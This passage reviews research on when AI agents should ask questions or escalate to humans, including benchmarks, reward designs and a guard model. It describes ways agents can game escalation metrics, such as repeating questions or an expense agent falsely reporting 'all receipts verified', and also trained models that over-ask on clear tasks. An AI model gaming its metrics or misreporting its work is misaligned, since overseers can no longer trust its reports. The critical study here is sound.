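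DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju avoid this by scoring each decision against the odds instead of the result. They tell the model how often a prediction like this one is right, then count a decision as correct if the model escalates below 75% and acts above it. With minimal reasoning and no mention of costs, GPT-5-mini made the correct choice 64.7% of the time. In real cases, the odds are rarely known. Reviewers can partly approximate this method by looking only at the information the agent had when it decided, and writing down their verdict before they learn how the case ended. They still need the outcomes to work out how much harm the misses did.

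### Ways to game each metric

Any of these numbers can improve without the agent's judgment improving, especially once a team's targets or the agent's training depend on it. The repeated questions in the table are an example. Suppose an agent asks 10 questions, and two of them each resolve one of four gaps. Its Ask-F1 is 29%. If it then asks one of those two questions 10 more times in different words, its precision rises from 20% to 60% and its Ask-F1 to 55%, although it has learned nothing new. Trinh and colleagues penalize repeated questions during training, but the Ask-F1 formula doesn't.

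| Metric | How to improve it without better judgment | What exposes this |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | Stop asking | Missed escalations in a random sample |
| Precision | Escalate only the most obvious case | Recall |
| Recall | Escalate everything | Precision, or the human time spent |
| Ask-F1 | Reword questions that already worked | A count of repeated questions |
| Cost-weighted score | Pick the cost ratio after seeing the results | Results at several ratios |
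| Paired accuracy | Learn the patterns that mark the altered version | New pairs with different wording |
| Repeat contacts | Make it harder to contact the company again | Follow-up calls to a random group of customers |

Reviewing a random sample of finished runs is the hardest check to game, because nobody knows in advance which runs the reviewers will read. But this check fails if reviewers read only the agent's closing report, because an expense agent that guessed the purpose of a dinner and wrote "all receipts verified" would pass. Reviewers need the receipts and the record of what the agent did with them.

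## Training agents to ask only when it matters

Penalizing every question discourages necessary questions as well as needless ones. Rewarding good escalation requires distinguishing between the two, which takes more information than the number of questions asked. Researchers have used lists of planted gaps, checklists of missing details, stated odds and costs, and labels on individual actions. Most of these are easy to get in an experiment but hard to get in ordinary work.

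### Paying for questions that hit a gap

Trinh and colleagues used HiL-Bench's planted gaps to train Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model. Ask-F1 makes a poor training reward because it is a single number given at the end of a long run, which doesn't show which question helped. The researchers split it into two parts. The agent earns 0.3 points for each question that hits a gap and loses 0.1 for each that is irrelevant or repeats one it has already resolved. At the end of the run, it also earns points equal to the share of gaps it found. If it finds three of four gaps with five questions, it scores $3 \times 0.3 - 2 \times 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.45$.

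They trained one model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks per domain. As before, a task counts as solved if one of three attempts succeeds.

| Test | Before training | After training in the other domain | After training in the same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database tasks, Ask-F1 | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Database tasks, solved | 11% | – | 24% |
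| Software tasks, Ask-F1 | 4% | 12% | 21% |
| Software tasks, solved | 1% | – | 7% |

An Ask-F1 of 46% is close to the 44.5% that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, scored on the full set of database tasks. The evidence that the agent asks better questions is fairly good, since 30 tasks contain over 100 gaps. Evidence that it solves more tasks is weaker, because the gain is only about four database tasks and two software tasks. Still, training did not reward the agent for solving tasks, so any gain in solved tasks presumably came from the answers it collected.

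Trinh and colleagues consider the transfer between domains their strongest evidence that the model learned a general skill, detecting uncertainty that it can't resolve alone. But the model may instead have learned to use the question tool more often and to ask narrow questions. That would improve its results in both domains, because both have the same tool, the same judge that rejects vague questions, and tasks that always contain three to five gaps.

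### Could the reward encourage needless questions?

Within HiL-Bench, a question that earns 0.3 points is never needless, because annotators kept only gaps that would spoil the result and that the agent couldn't guess. But the reward makes it worthwhile to ask speculative questions. If a question has a chance $h$ of hitting a new gap, its expected immediate reward is

$$0.3h - 0.1(1-h) = 0.4h - 0.1$$

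which is positive when $h$ is above 25%. In a task with four gaps, a hit also adds 0.25 to the final reward, and the break-even point falls to about 15%. The agent should then ask even if it expects five out of six such questions to miss.

That may be sensible when something is always missing, as it is in every training task, but the agent never learns what to do when nothing is missing. Suppose a certain kind of question uncovers a gap 40% of the time in training, for an average reward of 0.16. If only one in five real tasks had gaps, the same question would uncover one 8% of the time, and its average reward would be -0.05.

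The reward also treats all gaps as equally important. An agent that asks five useful questions earns 1.5 points for them, and the reward deducts nothing for the person's time. In a real project, many gaps are too small to justify an interruption.

Developers could fix much of this by adding training tasks with no missing information, where every question loses points, and by rewarding solved tasks. Trinh and colleagues tested the trained models only on tasks with missing information, so the experiment can't show whether the models learned to ask too often. AskBench provides some evidence on this.

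### AskBench

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) builds a benchmark by turning exam questions into conversations. A language model removes or blurs important details in each question and lists them in a checklist. In one example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes and acute chest pain becomes a question about "a patient" with chest pain, and the checklist includes the patient's age, history and heart readings. A second version of the benchmark keeps the details but adds confident false claims that the model being tested should correct. Each version has 400 questions from mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning.

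Another model plays the user, revealing only what the assistant asks for, and also acts as the judge. In training, the assistant loses 2 points if it gives a final answer before the last turn. If it asks a question instead, it loses 0.8 for asking about nothing on the checklist, earns 0.8 for asking about part of it, and earns 1 for asking about all of it. On the last turn, it earns 1 for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong answer, and loses 2 for asking another question.

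The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B this way. The table shows results on the questions with missing details. "Imitation" means training the same model to copy good conversations, without rewards.

| Model | Right answers | Obtained every missing detail | Asked after it had every detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| Prompt to ask questions first | 49.1% | 50.3% | 2.0% |
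| Imitation | 42.5% | 57.9% | 11.1% |
| Reward training | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, untrained | 56.7% | 12.4% | 0.0% |

Reward training clearly worked better than a prompt or imitation. But Gemini's result suggests that a model doesn't need to ask about everything on the checklists. Gemini obtained every detail in only 12% of cases and still answered 57% correctly, so in at least 44% of cases it was right without the full checklist. Either some of the removed details weren't essential, or the multiple-choice options revealed them. The training therefore rewards some questions that a stronger model wouldn't need to ask.

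Training did little harm to ordinary question answering. On complete questions, accuracy rose from 76.0% to 78.0% in mathematics and from 65.3% to 93.6% on medical exams. The version trained on false claims dropped to 72.0% in mathematics but scored 99.2% on the medical exams, above Gemini's 94.3%. The medical gains are suspiciously large for training in clarification. Practice at asking is probably not the main cause, because the training data included other medical exam questions and the same judge supplied the rewards and graded the test. Imitation did more harm, cutting the model's score on a test of health conversations from 52.6% to 24.7%.

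After training, the models asked questions too often. On a separate set of vague and clear tasks, the untrained model answered every clear task directly. The model trained on missing details answered 62.5% of them directly, and the one trained on false claims answered 50%. This is weak evidence on its own, because all the reported rates for clear tasks are multiples of one eighth, which suggests that there may have been only eight such tasks. But the reward should produce this behavior, since every training question was flawed and the penalty for a pointless question was less than half the penalty for an early answer. Zhao and colleagues treat the extra questions as a cautious tendency that developers can tune.

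### Including clear requests

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) train a model on both clear and ambiguous questions. The model gains 0.3 points for asking the user to clarify an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 for failing to ask. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear question, and gets nothing extra for answering one directly. A separate reward measures how much the user's reply raises the probability another model assigns to the correct answer, so vague clarifying questions earn less.

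On questions about financial tables, the trained 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. A version of the untrained model that could choose whether to ask did so on 33% and 41%, so it asked more often when it didn't need to. But only 16% of the questions were ambiguous. Out of 1,000 questions, the trained model would ask for clarification on about 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, so about six in ten of its requests would be unnecessary.

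The size of the bonus helps explain this. If a question has probability $a$ of being ambiguous, asking earns $0.3a - 0.3(1-a)$ on average and not asking earns $-0.3a$, so asking is better when $a$ is above one third. A developer who thinks the model asks too often can raise the penalty for asking when the question is clear, which is much safer than penalizing all asking.

A model trained to ask better questions can also ask fewer of them. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to clarify incomplete software tasks, with a check against redundant questions. An agent that received the answers solved 36.8% of the tasks, compared with 22.4% without clarification and 41.6% with complete instructions. The model averaged 3.0 questions per task, while GPT-5 averaged 5.1.

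### Teaching the cost comparison

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a model on the threshold rule itself. They first measured how eight models from four families behave without this training. The tasks came from records of human decisions: whether a hotel guest canceled, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers considered a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. As a separate check, they also tested models on a set of moral dilemmas.

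Each model received a scenario and the odds, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. It made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers varied the odds to estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalates half the time.

The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini and 56% for Qwen3.5-9B to 91% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the estimate was over 100%, meaning the fitted line never fell below 50% escalation, even at perfect accuracy. Model size didn't predict the threshold, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but the larger GPT model was less cautious. Replacing one model with another can therefore change the number of interventions a lot, even if both are equally accurate.

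The researchers then removed the odds and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). This method assumes that removing the odds changes only a model's confidence, not its willingness to escalate, which may not be quite true.

Averages can also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on toxic comments. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, 97%, and still escalated most decisions. A low intervention rate can thus come from high confidence, a low threshold or both, and the remedy depends on the cause.

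In tests of the remedies, the researchers penalized a wrong action four times as heavily as an escalation, so a model should act only when its chance of being right is above 75%. The table shows how often two models chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| What the model received | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The odds only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| The odds and the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
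| The odds and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| The odds, the costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, stating the costs and adding reasoning each had almost no effect alone, but doing both helped considerably. Reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less.

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on step-by-step examples worked even better. The examples showed how to read the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the correct choice essentially every time, including on the film task, which wasn't in its training data.

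When the researchers removed the odds, the share of correct choices fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy estimate, usually between 75% and 85%. The 84% overstates how well the model did, because it averages over cost ratios from 2 to 50. At a ratio of 50, the threshold is 98%, and almost any made-up estimate leads to the right choice. At a ratio of 4, where the estimate matters most, the model chose correctly only 48 to 68% of the time.

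The training therefore taught the model to compare costs but not to judge its own accuracy. A loan agent may have historical approval rates to work from, but a coding agent has no similar data for judging whether it has interpreted an unusual request correctly.

### Estimating what an answer would be worth

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that decides when to ask without training the agent. It lists several things the user might mean and simulates how the user would answer a question in each case. It then estimates how much the answer would improve the agent's next action, and the agent asks only if the improvement exceeds a threshold that the user can set.

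An agent that decides whether to ask based only on its uncertainty may ask which of two meanings is right even when the same action suits both. This method avoids such questions because the answer wouldn't change what the agent does. It also asks less when the user can easily correct a mistake afterward. On simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It scored about 6 points higher than an agent that always asked.

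The estimates depend on a language model's guesses about what users want and how they would reply. If the model's list of possible meanings omits the intended one, the method can't estimate the value of asking about it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased, so giving an agent more time to reason isn't a substitute for the method.

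### A separate component that decides

A developer can also leave the agent unchanged and put a second model between it and its tools. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small guard model that reads each action the agent proposes and chooses whether to execute it, ask the user or refuse. Most guards only label actions safe or unsafe. Separating asking from refusing matters because a user's approval can settle whether a large payment should go ahead, but it can't make stealing someone's password acceptable.

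About half of the training data come from agents using real business software, such as a ticketing system and a medical records system, and the rest from existing benchmarks. Two language models labeled each of 9,203 actions using a list of 14 patterns. The label "ask" applies to cases such as a payment without an amount, two files with the same name, and an irreversible action with a large effect. The researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set.

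The over-asking rate is the share of actions the guard asked about but should have executed, and the under-asking rate is the share it executed but should have asked about.

| Model | Accuracy | Over-asking | Under-asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar software** | | | |
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 3.7% | 57.8% |
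| **Email system not used in training** | | | |
| Safety Sentry | 85.4% | 16.5% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.8% | 11.5% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.3% | 30.9% | 7.7% |

DeepSeek-V3 has the lowest over-asking rate, but it executes more than half of the actions it should ask about. Safety Sentry has a big advantage in the first comparison because it was trained on thousands of examples with the same kind of labels as the test. Its lead is much smaller on the email results, which are a better guide to how it would perform in a new company.

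Developers can adjust the guard without retraining it. It executes only if "execute" makes up a large enough share of the combined probability it assigns to "execute" and "ask". The threshold that best balanced errors was 78% for a password manager, 50% for a database and 38% for a ticketing system. Lowering the threshold reduces interruptions but never turns a refusal into an action.

Even low error rates can produce many needless questions when most actions are routine. About a third of the test actions called for a question, which is probably a far larger share than in ordinary work. Suppose 980 of 1,000 actions are routine and 20 need a human. At the rates for familiar software, the guard would question 49 of the routine actions and stop 19 of the 20 that need a human. At the rates for the new email system, it would question roughly 160 routine actions. Users might then start approving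 requests without reading them, and the guard would no longer protect them even though it rarely fails to ask when it should.

The guard also checks actions, not whether the agent understood the request. The query for pit stops under 22 seconds only reads data, so the guard's rules would let it through even though the limit is a guess. The guard is better suited to catching an unauthorized payment. Another advantage is that penalizing the agent's own questions doesn't change the guard's threshold. The guard adds about 1.6 seconds per step, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent.

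### Which assumptions hold in real work?

| Method | Information it needs | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Trinh and colleagues | A list of planted gaps | Every task has important gaps |
| Zhao and colleagues | Checklists and right answers | Every question is incomplete or misleading |
| Li and colleagues | Ambiguity labels and right answers | People can label requests as clear or ambiguous |
| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju | The odds and the cost ratio | The agent knows how likely it is to be right |
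| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | The cost of a question | A model can predict what users mean and say |
| Chen and colleagues | A label for each action | The action shows whether it needs a human |

Real requests don't come with a list of what is missing. Developers can still create training tasks by removing details from their own past tasks, since the agent doesn't need the list once it is in use. But the lists will have mistakes. When Zhao and colleagues checked 50 of their generated checklists, 5 were clearly incomplete. A worse problem is that training only on incomplete tasks teaches the agent to assume something is always missing, which is wrong for most ordinary tasks. Developers can easily fix this by adding complete tasks.

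Developers rarely know exactly how much worse a wrong action is than a question, and the ratio varies from case to case. A rough estimate may be enough. If a wrong action is between 4 and 10 times as bad as a question, the confidence threshold for acting without asking lies between 75% and 90%, and the uncertainty affects only decisions where the agent's confidence falls in that range. Using a single ratio for a whole company is a bigger problem, because the same agent might handle tasks with very different stakes, such as booking a meeting room and deleting a customer's records.

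The assumption most likely to fail is that the agent's confidence is reliable. The fine-tuned Qwen model did the arithmetic perfectly but still performed little better than chance at a ratio of 4 when it had to supply its own confidence estimate. The coding agents in Kaddour and colleagues' tests were nearly as confident in failed solutions as in successful ones. Rewarding an agent for asking about missing information means it doesn't have to state a probability, but it still has to notice that something is missing.

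The simulated users are also much easier to work with than people. They reply at once, know the answer and don't get tired of questions, whereas a real manager may reply the next day, give a wrong answer or tell the agent to use its own judgment. Zhao and colleagues found similar conversation statistics with two other simulated users, but those were also language models.

User preferences can also be out of date. Chen and colleagues gave their guard a set of notes on what each user had approved in advance, and it used them well when they were clear. When the notes were contradictory or outdated, over-asking rose from 10% to 16% and under-asking from about 6% to 12%. An agent that remembers a manager's old permission to pay invoices may pay them without asking even after the manager has changed their mind.
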